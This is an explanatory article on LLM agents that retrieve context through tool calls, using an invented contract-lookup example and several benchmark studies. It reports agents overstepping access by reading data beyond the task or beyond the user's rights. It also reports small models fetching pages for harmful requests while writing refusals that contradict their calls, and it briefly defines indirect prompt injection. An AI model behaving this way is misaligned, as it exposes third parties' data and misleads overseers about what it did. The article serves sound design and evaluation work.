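# Just-in-time retrieval by tool calls: injection, unauthorised access, tool loops and reproducibility

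## How a model fetches its own context

In just-in-time retrieval, a large language model fetches information while it works on a task. It requests a search or a document through a tool, reads the result, and may then request something else. In the older arrangement, a fixed program picks the documents and puts them in the model's context at the start. With just-in-time retrieval, the model's output, rather than code an engineer wrote in advance, determines whether to look anything up, which search terms to use, which results to open, and when to stop.

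A model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's question, any documents and the record of the task so far. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one inference call (one request for output). This limit covers output as well as input, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent. A company's contract archive can easily exceed the limit, so something has to select which parts to put in the context.

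### The retrieval loop

A language model produces tokens and cannot open a file itself, but it can emit a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with, such as `read_file` and a path. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what shape their inputs take, the model determines when and how to call them, and ordinary code runs them.

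The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model that executes its calls and returns the results. An agent is the model and the harness working together. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The harness accounts for much of the behaviour people observe, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests both the model and the harness.

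One run of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the user's question.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. If there are calls, the harness reads the tool name and arguments out of each one, runs the operation and captures the output.
4. The harness appends the calls and their outputs to everything it sent before, and sends the whole text to the model again.
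5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a reply with no tool call in it.

The results appended in the fourth step accumulate in the context. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each request carries the whole conversation, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a document fetched early takes up room on every later pass. An agent can make hundreds of calls for a single user message and run out of context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold. The appended results are also in the same sequence as the instructions. In Anthropic's interface, a tool result is sent inside a message with the user's role, in a block that marks it as a tool result.

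For some tools, the loop runs outside the developer's program. When a developer enables Anthropic's own web search, Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results to the model, usually before the developer's program receives any reply. In that case, the developer sees the calls only afterwards and cannot intervene between a call and its result.

### A contract question in five calls

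In an invented example set in early October 2026, a purchasing clerk at a manufacturer asks an assistant when the contract with a supplier, Halden Packaging, renews and whether its notice period has changed. The assistant has four tools: `search_files` returns paths and short excerpts from the company's shared drive, `read_file` returns a document, `search_web` returns links with snippets, and `fetch_page` returns the text of a web page. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. (Anthropic also counts the model's reasoning and other outputs as part of the trajectory.) One plausible trajectory has five calls.

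| | Call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files`: "Halden Packaging contract" | Three paths with excerpts: a 2023 supply agreement, a 2025 amendment, an email with a price list |
| 2 | `read_file`: `halden/supply_agreement_2023.pdf` | The contract renews every 1 March for a year unless a party gives 60 days' notice; the supplier's published terms govern whatever the agreement leaves open |
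| 3 | `read_file`: `halden/amendment_2025.pdf` | The notice period becomes 90 days |
| 4 | `search_web`: "Halden Packaging standard terms notice period" | Links to the supplier's terms page and to two trade directories |
| 5 | `fetch_page`: the supplier's terms page | The current terms, with 90 days' notice for annual contracts |

The model then answers that the contract renews on 1 March 2027 and that the 2025 amendment raised the notice period from 60 days to 90. To leave, the company must give notice by 1 December 2026. Under the old clause, it would have had until 31 December.

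The model made the third call because the amendment appeared in the results of the first, and the fourth because of a clause in the 2023 agreement. No engineer had specified this sequence in advance. If the model had stopped after two calls, it would have given the clerk the wrong notice period and cited a genuine contract to support it. The last two calls were arguably unnecessary, since the amendment had already settled the question. A stricter harness might have refused them, and the model might not have made them on another run.

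The five results also have different authors. The two companies agreed the text of the contract and the amendment, while the web text came from whoever controls those pages. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that a model is likely to retrieve, so that the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and traced the problem to retrieval, which blurs the line between data and instructions.

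### Preloaded, hybrid and tool-only retrieval

The trajectory above is tool-only retrieval, because the model started with the clerk's question and no documents. With preloaded retrieval, a program would run the question against an index of the contract files, paste the five best-matching passages into the context and ask the model for an answer once. This is quick and often sufficient. But if all five passages come from the 2023 agreement, the model doesn't receive the amendment and can't search for it.

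Hybrid retrieval loads some documents first and leaves the tools available. For example, the program might look up the supplier in a contract register and load the agreement and every amendment. The model could then answer immediately or search the web. The term "just-in-time retrieval" covers both hybrid and tool-only retrieval, because in each the model can fetch more context.

| | Preloaded | Hybrid | Tool-only |
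|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the documents | A fixed program | The program first, then the model if it calls a tool | The model |
| What the context holds at the start | Instructions, question, selected passages | Instructions, question, tool descriptions, some documents | Instructions, question, tool descriptions |
| Inference calls for the clerk's question | One | One or more | Six in the run above |
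| What the harness can list before the model starts | Everything the model will read | The least that the model will read | The tools and what they can reach |

Commercial interfaces offer more than one way to retrieve context. According to OpenAI's documentation for web search, the older Chat Completions interface always searches the web before the model answers, while the newer Responses interface lets the model choose whether to search. In an earlier edition, OpenAI distinguished a plain lookup, in which the model passes the user's query to the search tool and relays the results, from "agentic search", in which the model reads the results and decides whether to keep searching. OpenAI warned there that agentic search takes longer.

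### From retrieval-augmented generation to search agents

Preloaded retrieval got its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector d(z) for each chunk z. An incoming question x became a vector q(x) in the same space, and the retriever ranked the chunks by the inner product d(z)·q(x). The generating model then read the question together with each of the top k chunks, and the system weighted the candidate answers y by how well their chunks had matched:

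p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the top k chunks.

On Natural Questions, a set of open-domain questions, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model in the comparison that answered from its parameters alone reached 36.6%. The system used the question itself as the search query and could not revise it after seeing the results.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-only browser. The model learned to issue the same commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, quote a passage and stop. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. In the tests, the harness cut off browsing after 100 actions. Unlike the loop described above, each step began with a fresh context, and the model's only memory was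 a written summary of the state so far.

A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got similar behaviour from a model without training it to search. The prompt contained a handful of worked examples, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text that changes nothing outside the context; an action calls a tool; an observation is what the tool returns. The model began with the question alone and could take three actions (search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer), so this was a small form of tool-only retrieval. The model works out what to fetch next in its thoughts. For example, it might note that a paragraph does not give the date and decide to try the other article.

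ReAct's scores were mixed. Removing its thoughts lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 25.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and from 60.9% to 58.9% on the fact-checking set FEVER. But on HotpotQA, a model that reasoned step by step without retrieval scored slightly higher than ReAct, at 29.4%. When Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of ReAct's HotpotQA failures by hand, they attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak and the model is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The format lasted, and present-day harnesses run recognisably the same loop.

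In ReAct the search strategy still came from examples that a person had written. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe how researchers moved on from handwritten prompts and supervised examples to reinforcement learning, in which the model runs its own searches and training makes the better-scoring runs more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the trainer samples a group of runs on one question, gives each a reward r, and computes the advantage of run i as

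A = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes runs that score above their group's average more probable and runs that score below it less probable. Because the reward is for the final answer, nobody has to mark which query was right. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) place Search-R1, a system that learned multi-turn search this way, in the same line of work. Part of such a model's search policy is in its parameters, so an engineer building on it cannot read that part as they would a prompt or a retrieval script.

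### Anthropic's "just in time" account

The phrase "just in time" comes from Anthropic's 2025 post on context engineering, which starts from the problem of context rot, its term for models recalling what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The post attributes this partly to the transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other. This means n tokens form n² pairwise relationships, which the model captures less well as n rises. Loading everything that might be relevant is therefore a poor policy even when it all fits. The aim should be to load the smallest set of tokens that makes the desired result likely.

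Agents built this way hold lightweight identifiers, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the data behind them only when a step calls for it. After its first call, the clerk's assistant had three paths and excerpts in its context but no complete document. The identifiers themselves help the agent choose what to load. Anthropic's example is a file called `test_utils.py`, which suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another among a program's core logic. In the contract case, the word "amendment" and the year 2025 in a file name were reason enough to open the file. The post calls this pattern progressive disclosure. The agent builds up its picture a layer at a time, using each result to make the next choice. File sizes hint at complexity and timestamps at relevance. The pattern doesn't work in a drive full of files with names like `scan_0047.pdf`, which don't indicate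 what the files contain.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines preloaded context with retrieval by tool calls. It loads files named CLAUDE.md in full at the start, then the model finds what else it needs with `glob`, which lists files by name pattern, and `grep`, which searches their contents. These commands work on the current files, so they don't rely on an index that could become outdated. For large datasets, the model can write targeted queries, store the results and inspect the first or last lines without loading the full data into its context.

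Anthropic acknowledges that exploring at run time is slower than retrieving data that a program has prepared. It also warns that an agent with poorly designed tools or too little guidance may fill its context with the results of badly chosen calls and fruitless searches, and may overlook the information that matters. It suggests that a hybrid of the two approaches may suit settings where the content changes less, such as legal and finance work, which would include the clerk's contract. This is practical advice from a company that sells agents, and its post gives no measured comparison of the arrangements.

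## Choosing which retrieval decisions to leave to the model

When retrieval moves from preloaded to tool-only, the model makes the five decisions in the table below, which a fixed program used to make. An agent that fetches its own context has more agency in the sense that it makes these decisions, which implies nothing about goals or understanding.

| Decision | Preloaded | Hybrid | Tool-only |
|---|---|---|---|
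| Whether to retrieve | Program, usually for every question | Program for the first documents, model for any more | Model |
| Which source | Program | Program first, then the model among the tools it has | Model, among the tools it has |
| What query | Program, often the user's question unchanged | Program first, then the model | Model |
| Which result to open | Program, by rank | Program first, then the model | Model |
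| When to stop | Program, after one pass | Model, up to the harness's limit | Model, up to the harness's limit |

A designer can also divide the decisions more finely than these columns do. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent in which the model writes each query and stops when it judges that it has enough information. But the retriever puts three passages in the context for every query, so the model doesn't choose which to open. The harness also limits the model to five searches.

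Leaving retrieval decisions to the model can greatly increase the number of possible retrieval sequences for each question. A fixed pipeline that pastes in the five best-matching passages produces one context per question, as long as its index stays the same. If a model instead searches six times and opens one of ten results each time, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences, even with the wording of each query held constant. If it may also stop at any point, including before the first search, the total is 1,111,111. Most of these sequences would never occur, and many would lead to the same answer. But there are too many for a reviewer to read, as they could the pipeline's single context, so they have to sample the agent's runs.

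### What delegation gains

Preloaded context often depends on material prepared earlier, such as an index or a written guide, which can fall out of date. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, by the website-building software company Wix, compared two groups of coding agents working on Wix's platform. One group fetched Wix's documentation from the web as they worked, and the other had only skills, which are packaged guides to particular kinds of task. When the task was to build an extension with Wix's command-line tools, the agents with documentation completed 85% of runs and those with skills completed 78%. One skill recommended a React library for a widget, although the project template used Wix's own component. The agent built the widget, ran into the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than the run with documentation.

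Where a skill matched the product, though, agents used 30–50% fewer tokens with it than with the documentation. On a separate set of tasks that involved calling Wix's web interfaces, both groups completed 80%. The agents also graded their own work. Wix had repaired the documentation before this comparison but used the skills as packaged, so the seven-point gap reflects the accuracy of the guidance at least as much as when the agents fetched it.

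Delegation should help most with questions that take several steps, because the right second query may depend on the first result. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version called direct corpus interaction. The agent has no search index, so it runs commands such as `grep` over the raw files, reads the lines around a match and composes its next command. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% correctly with this method. With a conventional retriever that compares embedding vectors, it answered 69.0% correctly. Direct corpus interaction also cost less in total, at $1,016 compared with $1,440.

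The experiment tests whether the model should also control what it sees of each document. It does not compare delegation with preloading, because both agents wrote their own queries and chose when to stop. The gain came largely from the finer control over what the model sees. The direct agent correctly answered 176 questions that the retriever's agent missed, and for 142 of these the retriever had already found at least one relevant document. The retriever's agent correctly answered 76 that the direct agent missed. Once the direct agent had found a useful document, it could search inside it for a name or date and use that in the next command. Much of the benefit remained when Li and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, only `grep` and a file reader. It scored 61% on a sample of 100 questions, against 45% with the vector retriever.

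Searching the files directly scales badly, though. On another 100-question sample, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. According to *GrepSeek* (2026), this kind of search can take up to an hour per query. *DR-DCI* (2026) restores the retriever as a tool. The agent can call it to bring documents into a local workspace, then use file commands on them there. This arrangement remained effective from 100,000 to 10 million documents. The model still chooses when to fetch more, but a ranking program again selects which documents the model can inspect closely.

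Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, compared fixed pipelines with agents more directly. They asked 51 questions about a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The report is mostly tables, and a figure's unit appears in a header a median of 13 lines above it. The unit may be lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), so someone who reads a passage without its header can misread a figure by a factor of 100. Their agent, READ, could list the files, view an outline, search for text and read a chosen span of lines, so it could extend the span upwards to include the header. All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

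| System | Who selects the text | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | Model, with text search and file reading | 58.8% | $0.058 |
| BM25 | Program, by matching words | 51.0% | $0.020 |
| Agent with a vector-search tool | Model writes queries, program ranks passages | 27.5% | $0.050 |
| Vector search | Program, by embedding similarity | 15.7% | $0.023 |

After tuning, the fixed vector pipeline reached 35.3%, which is higher than the agent that could query a vector index repeatedly. So being able to search again helped little when the search tool was poorly suited to the document. BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It leaves no retrieval decisions to the model and cost about a third as much as READ. READ was 7.8 points more accurate, but the difference was not significant (95%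 interval −9.8 to 25.5). BM25's answers were also better supported by the retrieved text, which contained every figure in the answer 67.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for READ.

These results all come from one document, and Tamang and colleagues wrote the test questions for their own system. They added about half of the questions after an earlier set of 25 showed no significant differences, and they acknowledge that the new questions covered areas where passage-based retrieval is weak. The results are a reasonable argument against using embeddings for dense financial tables, but they are little evidence that an agent is better than a well-chosen fixed search.

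The harness complicates such comparisons further. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with either `grep` or vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. They used four harnesses: Chronos, which members of the team had built, and the command-line products Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When the harness put results directly in the context, `grep` scored higher for all ten pairs of model and harness. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 with `grep` scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code, a larger gap than the one between the two search methods in either harness. Scores also depended on how the harness delivered results. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 93.1% when `grep` results appeared in the context and 55.2% when the harness wrote them to a file that the model had to open.

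Chronos also starts each run with 15 vector-search results and instructions for the type of question, so even its `grep` condition is a hybrid. This may explain part of its lead. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 with `grep` in Claude Code scored 76.7% on the full chat histories in the first experiment by Sen and colleagues, but the same setup scored 94.0% in their second, ahead of Chronos at 89.7%. An engineer can conclude that a score for "agentic search" doesn't carry over to another harness, but not which harness is better.

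### When the model does not search

When the model decides whether to retrieve, it may never request a document that is available, a failure that a fixed program doesn't have. It may also read data that the task does not need or keep searching after it has the answer, but a missing call is harder to notice because it leaves no record in the trajectory.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, measured this failure in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Its tests required Next.js 16 features too new for the models' training data. Vercel supplied the documentation as a skill, for which the model initially sees only a name and description and must make a call to load the rest. In 56% of cases the agent never made the call, and the pass rate was 53%, the same as with no documentation. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill raised the rate of use above 95% and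 the pass rate to 79%, but the wording mattered. Agents told that they must invoke the skill sometimes followed the documentation but missed changes that the project needed. Agents told to explore the project first did better.

Vercel then put an 8 KB index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a preloaded file like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and the pass rate rose to 100%. The index contained only file paths, so the agent still had to open the documents, which it was instructed to prefer to memory. This makes the result evidence for hybrid retrieval, although it is sometimes taken as a win for preloading. Vercel did not publish the number of tests, and a perfect score on its own suite does not predict results on other work. The 56% is more informative because other groups have found the same thing.

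How often an agent loads a skill depends heavily on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits of blockchain programs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used none with the same harness and skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents often failed to load relevant skills even when these were directly available, and that the problem grew when the skills were mixed with irrelevant ones or the agent had to search for them. An agent is also more likely to miss at least one skill when a task needs several. *Skill Roulette* (2026) considers a task that needs four skills, each with an independent 0.6 chance of being loaded and no chance to recover from a miss. The agent would load all four in about 13% of runs (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

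A model sometimes skips the search because it already has an answer from training, and that answer may be wrong. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that occasionally wrote its eventual answer into the search plan, then answered without using a tool, often incorrectly. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a study of small models, 33 of 66 failures involved false recall or distrust of the search results, and 23 involved bad or insufficient retrieval. Better training can presumably reduce errors like these, and a stronger model may make fewer of them.

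A stronger model may not help when nothing in the question suggests a search. *Keep It InMind* (2026) examines this problem in agents that store facts about a user and retrieve them later. The systems had kept the decisive fact and could produce it when asked directly, but failed when the question didn't resemble it. Searching more thoroughly doesn't solve this, because every new query starts from the same incomplete information. In the contract example, suppose Halden Packaging had signed a side letter under a former name, Norwick Cartons, and no other document mentioned the old name. An assistant wouldn't find the letter however many times it searched for "Halden". A contract register that linked both names to one supplier number would let a program load the letter immediately.

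### Declining to retrieve for a harmful request

A model can also make the opposite mistake and retrieve material it shouldn't. If a user asks for help with something dangerous, an operator might hope that the model will decline to fetch the material. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would do so. The study paired each of 296 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing refusals, with a real web page that would help someone carry it out. The model received the page's address and a tool for fetching it, and was asked either to carry out the harmful task using the page or to summarise the page. A call to the tool counts as "admission", since it admits the page to the context.

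All seven models fetched the page for at least 95% of the summaries, so they were able to use the tool. For the harmful requests, the fetch rate ranged from 7.8% to 89.9%. GPT-4o then graded each final response for harm, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 86% of a sample of 400 responses.

| Model | Called the tool for a harmful request | Harmful response after a call | Harmful response overall | Written refusal beside a harmful call | Called the tool with no address supplied |
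|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 51.1% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 42.2% | 11.5% | 44.6% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 68.7% | 42.6% | 27.5% | 30.1% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 76.8% | 69.6% | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 78.2% | 55.7% | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 86.8% | 78.7% | 46.6% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 100.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

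On average across the models, 74.5% of responses after an admitted call were harmful. This average gives each model equal weight, including Mistral-7B, whose 100% rate is based on 23 calls. Under a stricter standard that counts only explicitly prohibited content, the average is 59.5%. Neither figure measures how much harm retrieval adds, because a model that makes the call may already be likely to comply.

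A model can also skip the call and give a harmful answer from memory. Nawal and colleagues therefore add the two routes together:

P(harm) = P(call) · P(harm | call) + P(no call) · P(harm | no call).

For Mistral-7B, the overall harm rate is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67. A test that counted only harm through the tool would give 7.8% and make one of the more harmful models in the group appear the safest.

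Written refusals were a poor guide to what the models did. In 33.6% of the admitted harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Operators therefore have to check the calls themselves, because someone who reads only the text would conclude that the model had declined, when the harness had already received an instruction to fetch the page.

In a further test, Nawal and colleagues removed the address from the request. Six of the seven models made up an address and called the tool on 16.2–58.1% of the harmful requests. This shows that these models would start a retrieval on their own. However, the test stopped at the first call, and the harness returned the prepared page whatever address the model wrote. The researchers did not measure the quality of the invented sources or any harm that followed.

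The researchers split 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a phrase asking for detail, to find out which part the models were responding to. Replacing the operation with a neutral one changed the calling rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. A filter that looks only for dangerous topics would miss most of what affected the calling rate, and would also block legitimate questions on the same subjects. The rewording also changed how natural and actionable the requests were, so the 19 points can't be attributed to harmfulness alone.

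None of the remedies the researchers tried was dependable. Adding a safety warning to the instructions and making the tool description more restrictive lowered harmful calls by an average of 14.2 points in the six models with complete results, but raised them slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 80 written refusals cut harmful calls by 19.6 to 61.5 points in three models that continued to use the tool for benign requests, but damaged ordinary tool use in the other four. They also removed a pattern associated with the requested operation from the models' internal activations. On requests held out from the analysis, this changed the calling rate by 2.0 to 9.5 points in four models and had no clear effect in three.

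These models are small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the tool could only read, so the results don't establish how a large current model would behave or what would happen with a tool that sends messages or makes payments. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched the page for 21–44% of the harmful requests, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to small open models, although none of the three is near today's frontier. The study also doesn't show that preloading is safer, since a program that fetched every address it received would have fetched all 296 pages. Designers can conclude that a model's own decision to call a tool is too unreliable to be the only check on what enters the context.

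### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours dividing retrieval decisions between a program and the model. The program should load any document it can identify from the request if the answer could be wrong without it. The model should choose the rest, since what else it needs may depend on what those documents contain. If the program can identify every needed document in advance, preloading is enough and the tools add only overhead and risk. If it can identify none, the designer has to use tool-only retrieval and accept that some runs will miss a needed document.

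A hybrid need not make many more tool calls than a preloaded pipeline. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' memory of long tasks, one agent begins with an automatic search and uses further tools only if it judges the results insufficient. In a sample of 200 questions, it called one of its extra tools for 10.0% and the other for 23.5%. This design depends on the model recognising when the first results are insufficient, which is another decision it can get wrong.

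For the clerk's question about Halden Packaging, the rule leads to a hybrid in which the program loads the agreement and its amendment from the contract register. Suppose a tool-only assistant opened the amendment in 95 runs out of 100. In the other five, the clerk would get a deadline 30 days too late, which could tie the company to the supplier for another year. Loading the amendment every time prevents this and, because the document is short, adds little text to the prompt.

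The supplier's published terms matter only if the agreement leaves a point open. Nobody knows that until the agreement has been read, so the model can decide whether to fetch the terms. If the company had no register, the program could run a fixed search for the supplier's name and load every agreement and amendment it found, leaving the search tool available for anything filed elsewhere. If the clerk asked why Halden's prices had risen, the explanation might be in an email, an invoice or a news report about the cost of cardboard. No program could list those documents in advance, so tool-only retrieval would be better.

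## Deciding what the model may read, and how often it reads more

In the hybrid suggested for the clerk's question, a program loads the Halden Packaging agreement and its amendment, and the model may then fetch anything else its tools can reach. On a company's shared drive, that could include every other supplier's contract, the payroll folder and the legal department's memos. Someone has to decide which of these the assistant may open. A single limit isn't enough, because a file's usefulness doesn't determine whether the assistant is permitted to read it.

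### Task, user and owner

Three boundaries apply to any retrieval. The task boundary contains the data the agent needs to do what the user asked. The user boundary contains the data the user has a right to read through a job, a contract or the law. The owner boundary contains the data that the person or organisation controlling it allows to be read, which may depend on who is asking and why.

An agent over-retrieves when it crosses only the task boundary, fetching data that its credentials allow but the task doesn't need. Retrieval that crosses the user or owner boundary is unauthorised, even if the data would help with the task. The contract example includes cases of both.

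| What the assistant opens | Does the task need it? | May the clerk read it? | Does the owner permit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within all three boundaries |
| The contract of a neighbouring supplier, Hallam Plastics, in the same folder | No | Yes | Yes | Over-retrieval |
| The same contract, if Hallam's terms restrict it to the staff who manage that account | No | The drive allows it | No | Unauthorised retrieval |
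| Halden's public terms page, after the amendment has settled the question | No | Yes | Yes | Over-retrieval, with no loss of privacy |
| A legal memo on the Halden contract that the assistant's account can open and the clerk's cannot | Perhaps | No | No | Unauthorised retrieval |
| Unpublished terms on Halden's website, after the site has refused access | Perhaps | No | No | Unauthorised retrieval |

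The clerk was allowed to open the Hallam contract, and the assistant reveals nothing outside the company by opening it. But doing so puts Hallam's prices into the context the model is using to write about Halden, another supplier, and the clerk may forward the answer to Halden.

Unauthorised access to the legal memo is harder to spot. If the assistant uses its own account, with wider rights than the clerk's, the file opens without an error. That shows only that the account's credentials work. A back end that checked the clerk's rights would refuse the request.

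Sometimes the model reads too much because a tool returns more than the caller requested. The clerk's first search, for example, was for a contract but returned an excerpt from an email with a price list.

Whether the assistant needed to read a file also depends on when someone judges it. Suppose the assistant opens `halden_amendment_draft.docx` to check whether anybody signed it, and nobody did. In hindsight the file added nothing, but it would have been careless not to check. Benchmarks avoid this problem by specifying in advance which data the task needs. That works for simple lookups but much less well for open-ended research.

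### How far agents exceed the task

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured over-retrieval with 720 short requests across eight domains: banking, healthcare, e-commerce, email and calendars, human resources, smart homes, travel and social media. Each domain has six tools that return personal data. A banking agent, for instance, can fetch the current account balance, the savings balance, recent transactions, the holder's details, the cards on file or the saved payees.

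For 240 original requests, two annotators marked the minimal tool set, the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words. They agreed on all but 22, and the smaller set won in each disputed case. The researchers then paraphrased the requests to give precise, moderate and vague versions with the same minimal set. They ran every request three times on each of seven models and calculated

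inflation = number of tools called / number of tools in the minimal set.

An agent can score 1 by calling the right number of tools even if one of them is wrong, so the researchers also recorded the share of needed tools that each agent called.

| Model | Inflation | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 | 97% |
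| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 | 96% |

All seven models called more tools than they needed, averaging about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. DeepSeek-v3's average was low, but it also missed a fifth of the needed calls, so the low average doesn't show that it was better at identifying which calls were needed.

The wording of the request made the largest difference. Agents called almost exactly the minimal set of tools when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many when it was vague. In one banking episode, the user asked, "Give me an update on my finances." The agent fetched the current-account balance, transactions, savings balance, cards and account details, although the minimal set contained only the current-account balance.

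That example also exposes a weakness in the measure. The benchmark gives a vague request the same minimal set as its precise version, so it treats a request for an update on someone's finances as a request for one balance, which is not what most bank customers would mean. The figure of 2.7 shows how widely these models search when the wording gives them little guidance, but it can't establish that the narrowest reading was right.

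Zhang and colleagues found no detectable effect of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's token choices, on inflation at settings of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 (p = 0.367). The models also tended to over-retrieve in the same places. On average, 76% of the unneeded tools called by either model in a pair were called by both. An operator is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by lowering the temperature, and switching between these models would change the amount of unneeded retrieval more than the kind.

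Adding tools from unrelated domains raised inflation to 1.97 at 24 tools, and it then levelled off, reaching 2.00 at 36. Adding tools from the same domain had a larger effect. Two models tested on moderate and vague requests reached 3.60 with ten such tools and 4.21 with fifteen. A company's own systems, where many tools handle data about the same customers and suppliers, are probably closer to this second case.

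### Why an unneeded call can look worthwhile

*OverAct* includes a cost argument that would produce this behaviour. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task needs a particular tool. Omitting a needed call costs c⁻, and making an unneeded call costs c⁺. The expected costs of the two choices are then

calling: (1 − θ) · c⁺

not calling: θ · c⁻

Calling is the cheaper choice when θ · c⁻ > (1 − θ) · c⁺. Moving the terms in θ to one side gives θ · (c⁻ + c⁺) > c⁺, and therefore θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺). Writing r for the ratio c⁻/c⁺ and dividing top and bottom by c⁺ leaves

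θ > 1 / (1 + r).

If the penalty for omitting a needed call is nine times the penalty for making an unneeded one, then r = 9 and the threshold is 1/10. With c⁺ set to 1, a tool with a 20% chance of being needed has an expected penalty of 0.8 if called and 1.8 if omitted, so the agent should call it. At a 5% chance, the expected penalties are 0.95 and 0.45, so it should not. An agent with five tools at 20% each would call all five, and on average four calls would be unneeded. Vague wording gives many tools a moderate chance of being needed, so more of them pass the threshold at once.

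For the clerk's assistant, r could be far above 9. Missing the amendment might commit the company to another year with Halden, while opening an unnecessary contract uses very few tokens. But the token count leaves out the effect on Hallam Plastics, whose prices are now in the context. An agent that applies the formula correctly, but counts only its user's losses, can still read far more than the other people in the records would accept.

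Zhang and colleagues present the argument as an interpretation, and they calibrated it after collecting their results. They did not measure r inside any model. The formula also assumes that the agent judges each tool independently and that every unneeded call is equally harmful, although exposing a bank account number is worse than exposing a seat preference.

A simpler mechanism might account for much of the same evidence. The models may call tools whose descriptions resemble the request, without weighing the downsides of a call. In a sample of 240 requests, the researchers compared three features of each unneeded tool: how closely its description resembled the request, how long the description was and how many parameters the tool took. Only resemblance significantly predicted whether an agent would call the tool.

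### Instructions, permission lists and filters

The researchers tried five changes to the instructions. The table gives averages over all seven models.

| Instruction | Inflation | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 1.72 | 93% |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% |
| Perform only explicitly requested actions | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
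| Ask a question first if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 95% |

Only the exact permission list cut excess calls without losing needed ones. Having the agent ask a question may work better in practice than its score suggests, because the benchmark provided no answers and counted each question as a failure to call the tool.

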